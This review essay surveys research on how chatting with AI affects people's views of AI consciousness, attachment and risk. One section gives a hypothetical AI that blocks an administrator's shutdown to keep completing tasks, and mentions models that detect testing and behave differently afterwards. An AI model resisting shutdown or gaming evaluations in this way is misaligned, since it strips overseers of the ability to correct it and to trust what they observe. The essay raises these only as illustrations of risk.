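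These answers are some of the best evidence that a conversation with one system can change attitudes to AI as a whole, because the questions were about AI assistants and did not mention the one in the trial. However, people may still have had it in mind after talking to it for four weeks. The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from warm models making AI seem more conscious and how much came from cold models making it seem less so.

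In the single-session trial, warm models made almost no difference to people's belief that AI is really conscious (0.9 points, which could be chance). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one AI to all of them. That is plausible, but participants in the single-session trial answered these questions about a month after their conversation, so the conversation might have changed their beliefs at first and the effect might have worn off before they were asked.

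### Too much warmth and the uncanny valley

People preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth. Liking, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at around 0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this dip to the uncanny valley.

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until the likeness is nearly complete and liking suddenly gives way to unease. He thought liking recovers only when the robot looks and moves just like a healthy person. The drop is called the uncanny valley because it forms a valley on a graph of liking against human likeness. One of Mori's examples was a realistic artificial hand, which shocks people when they shake it and find it cold.

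A text-only chatbot has no skin or face, so any uncanny valley for chatbots would have to come from the mind they seem to have. People may be comfortable with a tool that shows no feelings and with a person who has them, yet be disturbed by a machine that seems to feel. *Feeling robots and human zombies* traced the unease to signs of experience rather than signs of agency. The Replika users who became afraid when the chatbot hinted at consciousness would fit this account.

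The dip in the trial fits this explanation less clearly. In its favour, the warmest model was still coherent, so people were not reacting to garbled text. Belief that AI really is conscious also kept rising with warmth even as liking fell, as one would expect if a seeming mind put people off. But the researchers asked whether the AI was likeable and engaging, not whether it was eerie, so a low score could mean that someone found the model creepy or just tiresome.

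Most people would also be put off by a human stranger who flattered them, announced strong emotions and claimed to have been through everything they had. This ordinary dislike of excess can explain the dip more simply than a special reaction to machines can. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing people the same effusive messages under a human name. If people disliked them just as much, the problem would be excess, but if they objected only when the messages came from an AI, that would support an uncanny valley of minds.

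### Being told what the chatbot is

An experiment with students in Germany came close to that comparison, though with less effusive messages. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take turns answering questions with an unseen partner, an exercise psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some people got small-talk questions, while others got deeper ones, such as one about their most treasured memory.

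No partner was present. The answers came either from real students, who had written them earlier, or from Google's PaLM 2, a language model the researchers had told to invent six students and answer as them. Afterwards, people rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ordered by how much the circles overlapped.

When all participants believed their partner was human, those who discussed the deeper questions felt closer to the partner if the answers came from the AI (4.5) than if they came from students (3.9). With small talk, participants felt slightly closer to the students, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers to the deeper questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words. But the answers came from only six real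 students and six invented ones, so the result may partly reflect the particular students used.

The invented students described treasured memories of things that never happened, much as the warm models in the UK trials claimed experiences they had never had. Such disclosures brought people closer when they appeared under a human name. This suggests that talking about oneself doesn't in itself put people off, and that some people might object to a machine claiming a personal life. The evidence is limited, because the students were answering a question about themselves in a single 15-minute exchange, while a warm model may bring up its feelings unprompted day after day.

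People who were told their partner was an AI felt less close to it, averaging 3.7 compared with 4.2 for those told it was human. They also wrote shorter answers (182 words compared with 198). They may have felt less close because they put in less effort, or put in less effort because they expected little from an AI. Their feeling of closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation, nearly as much as it did for people told their partner was human.

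The paper's full title adds that the AI did better "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the results justify. The averages do imply that the AI lost its lead among people who were told they were talking to an AI, since its answers and the students' both scored about 3.7. But when Kleinert and colleagues tested directly whether the label changed the size of the AI's lead, they found no significant effect.

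People's expectations about a chatbot's intentions also affect these feelings. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told each participant one of three things about a mental health chatbot: that it cared about them, had no motives, or would try to manipulate them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the 310 participants then talked with the chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether to recommend it to a friend. About half used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA. The table gives their average ratings out of 7.

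| Rating | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3: felt a personal connection | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| ELIZA: felt a personal connection | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The descriptions clearly changed the ratings of GPT-3, but the small differences in ELIZA's ratings could be chance. A chatbot apparently has to be reasonably capable before people can see it as caring. ELIZA also scored much lower than its 1960s reputation would suggest, though these participants had modern chatbots to compare it with, and nobody had told them to pretend they were seeing a psychiatrist.

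People who were warned that GPT-3 was manipulative trusted it less, but felt as connected to it as people who were told that it had no motives. Many did not believe the warning. MIT News reports that only 44% accepted it, compared with 79% of those given the neutral description and 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring. It may therefore be easier to convince people that a chatbot is well-meaning than that it is manipulative, at least when it behaves politely and gives no sign of bad intentions.

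MIT News also describes a feedback loop, in which people who thought the AI was caring wrote to it more positively and received more positive replies. The measurements of tone support a negative loop better than a positive one. Among GPT-3 users who judged the chatbot manipulative, both sides' messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who judged it caring, the users' messages showed no upward trend, and the chatbot's rose on only one of two measures. The cause of the negative trend is also unclear, because the researchers grouped people here by what they had concluded about the chatbot rather than by what they had been told about it. Suspicion may have made some conversations more negative, and other people may have become suspicious because the conversation was going badly.

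### Voice and heavy use

A voice should strengthen feelings, since it adds tone, pauses and laughter to the words. Data from ChatGPT seem to support this. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for 25 signs of emotional use, such as pet names or seeking support, in almost 400,000 conversations. Most of the signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. But users chose the format themselves, and people who want company are more likely to choose voice than people who want practical help, so voice may not account for the whole difference.

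OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial to remove this problem. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned people to have personal conversations, have impersonal ones or choose their own subjects. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

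Early accounts of the trial favoured voice. Phang and colleagues reported that people who used voice had better emotional wellbeing than people who typed for the same length of time. That comparison loses much of the benefit of random assignment, because the format can affect how long people choose to use the chatbot, so those who type for an hour a day may differ in many ways from those who talk for an hour a day. In a later version of the trial's main paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes.

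This need not conflict with the UK trials, where warmth increased attachment but left loneliness and mood unchanged after a month. Three of the four outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial concerned people's social lives and habits, which probably change slowly. A voice could still make a conversation more moving or unsettling at the time. Fang and colleagues found that both the users and ChatGPT behaved differently across conditions.

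The clearest pattern in the trial was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. Outside the trial, a small group of heavy users accounts for a large share of emotional conversations with ChatGPT. In Phang and colleagues' survey of 4,076 respondents, the heaviest users of voice were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Even among the heavy users, only a minority saw it as a friend.

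Heavy use may make people lonelier and more dependent, or lonely and dependent people may use chatbots more. The MIT Media Lab describes these links as correlations and says the study's design cannot establish causes. The UK trials cannot show which is true either, because everyone in the longer one was asked to talk for the same few minutes a day. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to long or short daily sessions, which would be hard to justify ethically if they suspected that long sessions do harm.

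## Do people come to believe that the AI has a mind, and does that make it seem more threatening?

About one in six Americans believes that sentient AI already exists, roughly the same share as in 2021, before ChatGPT. Many more people say a chatbot has seemed conscious to them. In surveys, people who see more of a mind in AI tend to feel less threatened by it. In experiments, however, people find AI more threatening when they read that it acts independently.

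A conversation could make AI seem dangerous by first convincing someone that the AI has a mind, which the person could then come to see as a threat. Neither step is inevitable. Someone can enjoy a lifelike conversation and still think of the chatbot as a machine, or decide that it has feelings and feel sorry for it rather than threatened.

### How many people think AI is conscious?

Researchers usually define consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, and sentience as the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Surveys use both words, and the share of respondents who attribute either capacity to AI ranges from a small minority to a large majority.

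The highest figure comes from the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, who asked 300 US adults about ChatGPT. In the University of Waterloo's 2024 announcement of the results, Colombatto said that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". The Collective Intelligence Project, which has surveyed thousands of people in more than 70 countries, asked about personal experience instead. Its *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that more than a third said they had felt that an AI understood them or seemed conscious.

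Other surveys found much less belief. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 825 US adults in May 2024 to estimate a probability. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has repeated its questions with nationally representative samples of Americans since 2021. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) reports its latest results, from November 2026. The institute is a non-profit think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, possibly including AI.

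| Survey | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo | Could ChatGPT be conscious? | Two-thirds granted it some degree of consciousness |
| CIP | Have you felt that an AI truly understood your emotions or seemed conscious? | 36% yes |
| Sentience Institute | Do sentient robots or AIs exist now? | 17% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues | How probable is it that AI systems have subjective experience now? | Median answer 5% |

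All four results could be true of the same public. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI is conscious could count among the two-thirds in the first survey who granted ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness. They would probably still say no, or "not sure", when asked whether sentient AI exists. The mean answer in the probability survey was 16%, well above the median, because some people gave much higher figures than most.

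The share of people who say that sentient AI exists also depends heavily on whether they can answer "not sure". In the late 2024 wave of AIMS, 17% said that it existed, 45% said that it did not and 38% were unsure. If the unsure respondents had had to choose, the share saying yes could have been anywhere from 17% to 55%.

Survey results also depend on how participants are recruited. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Only 11% believed that sentient AI existed. Researchers often use Prolific for experiments on attitudes to AI, so their participants may be more sceptical about AI sentience than the public.

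CIP's question combines two experiences, so a person who felt that a chatbot had understood why they were upset could say yes without thinking it was conscious. Views also differ greatly between cultures, which the worldwide figure doesn't show. When CIP presented a statement that AI is a machine without consciousness, 93% to 100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe.

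### "It seemed conscious" and "it is conscious"

A chatbot can seem conscious to someone who firmly believes it isn't. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, compares the impression to a cognitive illusion that persists after the person rejects it. Two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Andrei Yershov, who confided in ELIZA while knowing it was a program, may have had a similar experience, and so may some of the people in CIP's 36%.

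The distinction is useful because researchers can measure the impression far more easily than they can determine whether it is correct. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, notes that most experts doubt that current AI is conscious but have no agreed theory of consciousness, even for humans. Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious is little help, since developers train models on human writing and then usually steer what the models say about themselves. In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered this question with a flat no, which Comșa attributes to this training.

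Some behaviours make an AI seem to have a mind more than others do. In CIP's surveys, 58% of people found it convincing when an AI adapted to them, for example by gradually changing its tone or asking unprompted questions. Only 37% found statements of empathy convincing. In a small Korean study that Comșa describes, people who read conversations with a chatbot judged it more likely to be conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and less likely when it displayed a lot of knowledge.

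These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can offer sympathy for a user's feelings without suggesting that it has any of its own. If larger studies confirm the result about knowledge, people may misjudge danger, because a very knowledgeable system may be able to do more harm than an ignorant one, yet people may see less of a mind in it.

### Does talking to AI create the belief?

In a survey, Colombatto and Fleming found that the more people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Colombatto took the results to show that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something very unlike us has a mind. But people who already suspect that a chatbot has a mind may find it more interesting and so use it more, and the survey can't establish that the conversations came before the belief.

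The AIMS results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conversation strongly increases belief in AI sentience. In 2024, 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample, yet a smaller share of the Prolific sample believed in sentient AI. The two samples also differed in education, politics and religion, so the comparison does not show that experience with AI makes people sceptical.

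Survey trends also suggest that ordinary chatbot use does not regularly persuade people that AI is sentient. The Sentience Institute reports that Americans became more likely to say that AI has emotions and feelings between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, but that their answers had returned to the 2021 level by 2026. People also felt less socially connected to AI than before. The share who believed that sentient AI exists was 18% in 2021 and 17% in 2026, a difference well within the margin of error of about 3 points, even though chatbot use grew enormously in those years.

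Novelty may explain the temporary rise. People may have been impressed when they first used a fluent chatbot, then become used to it and noticed its mistakes. The questions are also about robots and AI in general, so the answers may not reflect a change in what users believe about their own chatbot.

The best evidence that conversation can lead people to believe AI has a mind is still the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. By the end, people who used warm models were slightly more inclined to think AI is conscious than people who used cold ones. A warm chatbot may persuade some of its regular users without changing national figures much.

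### Do people who see a mind in AI fear it more?

In a supplementary AIMS survey reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 US adults about both minds and danger. They measured perceived threat by asking whether people agreed that robots and AIs may be harmful to them personally, to people in the United States and to future generations. Because the statements use the word "may", someone who thinks harm is possible but unlikely can agree with all three.

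They measured existential risk separately, with three other statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that humanity will be able to control powerful AI (scored in reverse), and that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. The last statement is about priorities, so someone who thinks a disaster is improbable could still agree with it because the stakes are high. In 2023, 48% of US adults agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, a figure quoted in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

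People who saw more of a mind in large language models tended to feel less threatened by AI and to see less existential risk from it. They also trusted AI more and cared more about how people treat it. This suggests that the impression of a mind is not generally alarming.

But the correlation does not show that seeing a mind in AI makes people feel safe. People who already like AI may be more willing to believe it has a mind and, through the affect heuristic, to judge it less risky. Another factor could also influence both beliefs. For example, science-fiction fans in the survey felt more positive about AI and trusted it more, and years of stories about likeable robots might affect their views of both its mind and its dangers. Pauketat and colleagues call for experiments to test what causes the correlation.

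Another problem is how the survey measured minds. It averaged people's ratings of language models on 14 capacities, including being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping to goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who thinks AI has those qualities will naturally feel less threatened by it. The average also included seeking power and deciding one's own goals, which could have the opposite effect. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups: these self-directed capacities, emotions and feelings, and reasoning and friendliness. The correlation with threat combined all three, so it doesn't show which kind of mind people fear.

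Later waves of AIMS add some evidence against the idea that fear of AI depends on seeing feelings in it. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that agreement with one statement about AI harming people rose from 69% in 2021 to more than 82% in 2026. People attributed fewer feelings to AI in the second half of that period, so something else must have driven at least some of the increase in worry.

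As worry rose between 2021 and 2026, agreement that sentient AI would deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect it fell from 59% to 51%. In the Sentience Institute's announcement, Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, suggested that people resist extending moral concern to sentient AI as though it already existed. Alternatively, people may have come to dislike AI for reasons such as job losses and then become less generous towards it in every respect.

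### Why do people want to ban sentient AI?

When asked directly in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and only 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI has also grown. In the main AIMS survey, it rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. But the supplementary survey of 2023, conducted at almost the same time as that year's main survey, found 69% in favour. Its questions were mostly about risk and safety, while the main survey's were mostly about morality. Thinking about danger shortly before answering may therefore have raised support by about seven percentage points, as much as it rose in the main survey between 2023 and 2026.

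In a different survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, 41% disagreed, and 28% were neutral or said they did not know. AIMS excludes people with no opinion from its percentages, which makes support look higher. The phrase "subjective experience" may also sound less like science fiction than "sentience in robots/AIs".

Few supporters of a ban on sentient AI seem to be motivated by compassion rather than fear, though some philosophers want to stop its development because such machines might suffer, possibly in vast numbers. In the 2023 supplement, people who favoured bans on sentient AI and on technological changes to the human body tended to see AI as more threatening and to care less about its treatment.

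### Autonomy is more frightening than feeling

Gray, Gray and Wegner's distinction between agency and experience suggests why some minds may seem more threatening than others. On this account, a machine with agency should provoke fear, because it can pursue a goal that conflicts with ours and may be good at getting its way. A machine with experience can suffer, so it should seem vulnerable and invite sympathy, and people have a reason to treat it well.

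Pauketat, Shank and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both, or neither. The researchers then measured how much of a mind people saw in that AI, and also their moral concern about AI in general and how threatening they found it.

| Description of the AI | Effect on moral concern | Effect on perceived threat | Effect on support for regulation |
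|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Small rise | Rise | None |
| Sentient | Larger rise | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The results broadly support the account. They also show that reading about one AI can change how threatening people find AI as a whole. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening but did not change support for regulation, so greater fear does not necessarily lead people to want stricter laws.

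Many people may call sentient AI dangerous because they assume that it would also act independently. When the researchers described an AI as sentient, people thought it was more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than when they described an AI as autonomous and people thought it was more sentient. Someone who imagines a machine that can feel may also imagine that it resents its work and wants to escape. If so, the surveys are measuring fear of independent action, even though their questions mention only experience.

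This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI with both cognitive and emotional abilities seemed scarier than one with either alone. People who already consider a machine capable may therefore fear it more if it also seems to have feelings. The Replika users who were alarmed by talk of a soul were also reacting to signs of an inner life, although the chatbot's stated wish to become a different kind of machine could suggest agency.

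*Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports four studies from Maastricht University, with 1,897 participants in total, that connect autonomy with a more extreme set of beliefs. These are conspiracy theories that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity, or that AI will do so itself. The paper proposes that people are more likely to believe these theories if they think that AI acts autonomously and that AI and humans have little need of each other.

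The first study, a survey of 300 people, found the expected pattern. The second and third were experiments with 400 people each that varied how autonomous and interdependent AI seemed. Conspiracy beliefs were stronger when AI seemed more autonomous and when it seemed less interdependent with people. The fourth study repeated the second with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China. It found the same effects, but such beliefs were more common in one culture than in the other.

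In most cases, perceived threat to society helped explain the effect. People who saw AI as more autonomous found it more threatening, and those who found it more threatening were more inclined to believe the conspiracy theories. The experiments give good evidence that perceived autonomy affects these beliefs, but weaker evidence that it does so by making AI seem threatening. The researchers varied how they portrayed AI but only measured the sense of threat, so belief in the conspiracy theories could have caused the sense of threat rather than resulted from it.

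None of these experiments involved a conversation. Someone reading a description learns directly that an AI is autonomous, but a chatbot user has to infer it from what happens on the screen. If the experimental results carry over to real use, an AI agent that books travel or writes software without supervision should cause more alarm than a companion chatbot, because the agent displays autonomy and the chatbot mostly displays feeling. This should be true even if the agent never says anything unsettling.

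### Fearing malice and dismissing danger

People who judge AI by its apparent mind can mistakenly assume that a machine must feel hostility to be dangerous. They may then fear malice in a system that has none, perhaps because it produced a menacing sentence, or wrongly decide that a system is harmless because it has no feelings.

An AI could cause serious harm without feeling anything. Suppose a company uses an AI to run its computer systems, and training has made the AI very good at choosing actions that get tasks done. An administrator decides to shut it down. The AI predicts that fewer tasks will get done if it is off, so it rates blocking the shutdown above allowing it. It could block the shutdown without fearing it, much as a chess program defends its king without being afraid of losing.

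The same reasoning applies to deception. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses situational awareness, which is a model's ability to report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and adjust its behaviour. A model that can tell when its developers are testing it could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. To judge that danger, researchers need to know what the model can detect, plan and do, but not whether it has experiences.

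Many lay people seem to link an AI's abilities to subjective experience more closely than AI researchers do. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the abilities the survey listed. Someone who shares the public's view and is sure that AI has no feelings may wrongly conclude that it can never become very capable, and so never very dangerous.

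People can fear AI without imagining a hostile machine. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone who worries that a criminal will use a chatbot to plan an attack need not believe the chatbot has a mind.

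Mistakes about AI consciousness also matter for how people ought to treat AI, whether or not it seems threatening. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, consider four possible futures, in which AI is or is not conscious and society is right or wrong about it. They think the worst outcome would be for society to deny that AI is conscious when it is, because people might then cause suffering on an enormous scale. The next worst would be for society to believe that AI is conscious when it is not, and neglect humans and animals for its sake.

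Sympathy for AI could create danger. Comșa notes that some researchers warn that granting AI rights indiscriminately, such as a right to continued existence, might eventually threaten humanity. People who believed a chatbot could suffer might find it less threatening and oppose shutting it down even if it had begun to cause harm, which would make it harder to control.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) makes the strongest case that consciousness affects the danger, and argues for building AI that is provably not conscious. Its example is an AI that sees itself as a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more wellbeing from resources than anyone else that maximising total wellbeing would mean giving it everything. Such an AI might conclude that it was morally right to favour machines over people, or even to kill everyone. The paper accepts that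 non-conscious AI could still have the wrong goals, and that people could still misuse it. The danger in its example also depends on what the AI believes about itself, and an AI with no experiences could act on a mistaken belief that it had them.

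## Does talking to a chatbot change what people believe about AI risk?

A short conversation can make people less afraid of the chatbot they just used, and perhaps less afraid of AI in familiar settings such as medicine. Experiments have found no similar effect on people's hopes for AI or their general attitude towards it. Chatbots can weaken firm beliefs by arguing against them, but nobody appears to have tested whether talking to one changes how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

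### Less fear of one chatbot

The most direct test is *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025). The study involved 220 people and took place in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had still never used a chatbot. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and others had none. The researchers compared the two groups' feelings about the chatbot and about AI in medicine, recruitment and government.

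People who had talked with the chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more. They also had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. They were less afraid of AI in concrete uses such as medicine, but just as afraid of it in more abstract or speculative areas. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

In the title's terms, fear of the chatbot is a local attitude and hope for society is a global one. Attitudes to AI in medicine fall somewhere between the two. Someone who has just watched a chatbot answer questions can easily imagine it answering a patient's questions, but will find it harder to imagine how AI might change a government.

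The conversation might have reduced fear in either of two ways. People may have enjoyed it and judged the chatbot safer because they liked it, as the affect heuristic predicts. Or they may have expected something formidable and found a program that made obvious mistakes. Schmidt and colleagues found both more enjoyment and more criticism, so either explanation is possible.

The difference matters because models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5. If enjoyment reduced the fear, a pleasant conversation with a 2026 model should reduce it too. If disappointment reduced it, a 2026 model could have the opposite effect, because a newcomer might find it far more capable than expected. The experiment would be hard to repeat because most people have now used chatbots or heard a great deal about them.

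The experiment's size also limits what can be concluded from the lack of any change in hope. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 110 people. An experiment that size will usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but usually miss one of 0.2. So the conversation probably had no large effect on hope, but it could have had a small one.

### Five days of friendly conversation

A single short conversation may not be enough to change general attitudes. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), from Singapore Management University, tested a longer period. In one week, 52 undergraduates talked with ChatGPT as they would with a friend, for about five minutes on each of five consecutive evenings. They began by pasting in a standard prompt that made its replies friendly. In another week, they wrote a journal instead.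 The researchers randomized the order of the activities for each student and surveyed the students at the end of each week.

| What students rated | After chatting | After journaling | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude to AI (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.40 | Yes |
| Trust in AI (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | Yes |
| AI's empathy (0 to 100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | Very unlikely |
| How alive AI seems (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | Unlikely |
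| How human-like AI seems (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | Yes |
| How likeable AI seems (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Feeling safe with AI (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.51 | Yes |

After a week of chatting, the students thought AI understood them much better, but their general attitude to it was almost the same. The margin of error, which is fairly narrow for such a small study, suggests that chatting improved that attitude by no more than about 0.1 points on the five-point scale, compared with journaling.

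The order of the two weeks could have hidden a lasting effect, however. About half the students chatted first and journaled afterwards, with a weekend in between. If chatting had permanently changed their view of AI, they would have brought the new view into the journaling week, and their answers to the two surveys would have been similar. The researchers took no measurements before the experiment, so they can't rule this out. For the same reason, they can't tell whether chatting made AI seem more empathetic or a week of journaling made it seem less so.

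The paper suggests that people may come to see chatbots as a separate kind of living thing, because ratings of how alive AI seemed rose by a statistically significant amount (0.28 points) while ratings of how human-like it seemed did not. But the human-likeness ratings rose nearly as much (0.22 points) and only narrowly missed significance. Larger studies might find that both rise.

All the participants came from one university and probably knew AI better than most people do. Another 34 students signed up but missed the briefing, broke the rules or dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more willing to talk to a chatbot every night. The students were never asked how likely AI is to cause harm. Even the safety scale used word pairs such as "anxious" and "relaxed", so it measured how students felt, not how dangerous they thought AI was.

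### Why a pleasant conversation may not change beliefs about society

People who like a chatbot but don't change their minds about AI may be reasoning well. Someone who spends an hour planning a holiday with a chatbot learns that it is polite and knows about train travel, but learns almost nothing about whether employers will use AI to reject job applicants unfairly, or whether developers can keep control of much more powerful systems. If they were worried about those things before the conversation, they have little reason to worry less after it.

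Some beliefs about AI in general seem to change with repeated contact, such as the belief that AI assistants are conscious in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. The Singapore students' ratings of AI's empathy are similar, since the survey asked about AI technologies generally. Both concern what AI is like, which people may feel they can judge from a conversation. To judge what AI will do to society, they would need evidence that an ordinary conversation doesn't provide.

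People who use AI a lot seem less worried about some of its dangers. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public who used generative AI more were less likely to agree that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it, and more likely to think that such AI would treat humanity morally. Regular use may reassure people, but people who were never worried may also use AI more. The survey can't separate these explanations, although experiments could.

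### Trusting a financial adviser

Research on chatbots and "risk perception" often concerns how risky people think it is to rely on a particular service. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the adviser, which combined a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or procedural writing style. Afterwards, participants rated how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

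The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that anthropomorphism indirectly reduced perceived risk by increasing trust. People rated the fully human-like adviser about 0.6 points more human than the fully machine-like one on a seven-point scale, mostly because of its writing style, but they trusted all eight versions about equally. Human-likeness was linked to trust only when the researchers compared people who saw the adviser as more human with people who saw it as less human, whichever version they used. This correlation doesn't show that seeming human increased trust, because people who like technology may both find an adviser more human-like and trust it more.

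The researchers distinguished cognitive trust, which is confidence that the adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is a feeling that it is warm and cares about the user. People with more cognitive trust thought its recommendation less risky, but those with more affective trust did not, and in some analyses they thought it slightly riskier. This is weak evidence against the idea that a warm chatbot makes people feel safe simply because they like it. For decisions such as investments, people may want competence and regard friendliness as irrelevant, or even as a sales technique.

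The link between an adviser's human-likeness and perceived risk also varied with how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who said they knew little, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with a fall of 0.09 points in perceived risk through cognitive trust, and a direct rise of 0.04 points that could be chance. Among those who said they knew a lot, the fall was 0.06 points and the direct rise was 0.16. Leaving out affective trust, these add up to slightly less perceived risk from a human-seeming adviser among the first group and slightly more among the second. These differences are tiny on a seven-point scale, and the full analysis explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

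Reani and colleagues asked only about the risk of following one piece of investment advice, not about what AI might do to the banking system or to society. Their result is useful to a bank that wants customers to question what its chatbot tells them, but it doesn't show that human-like design makes people less concerned about AI's dangers in general.

### Does a human-like tone make an argument more convincing?

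The conversations in these experiments were mostly about everyday matters or investments. A chatbot might influence a belief much more if it argued about it directly. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who named none described another belief that most experts would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used facts and evidence to try to talk each person out of the belief in two rounds of chat.

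The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and instructed the model to write in either a neutral or a human-like tone. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and in other beliefs by 5. Neither the tone nor the label made a detectable difference. The result for the label is less certain than the result for tone, because about a fifth of those told they were talking to an expert suspected it was an AI.

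Everyone in this experiment heard arguments against their belief, so it had no comparison group to show how much confidence would have changed anyway. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) included one. Its 554 participants, who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, each described a conspiracy theory about the disease. A control group then chatted with an AI about the fire service, and their confidence in the theory rose by less than a point. Confidence fell by 7 points among people who knowingly debated the theory with an AI.

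A third group debated the same model but believed they were talking to a person, such as a trainee journalist. Their confidence fell by about 13 points, nearly twice as much, even though the researchers had the model write in a human-like style for both groups. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the difference.

This conflicts with the finding by Boissin and colleagues that the label made no difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI when the subject is their health, and that they have become more wary of chatbots in general. The researchers may also have exaggerated the effect by removing 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade, and similar people would have stayed in the group that knew it was talking to an AI. The researchers found no difference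 in age, education or initial belief between the people they removed and those they kept, but they couldn't check how persuadable they were.

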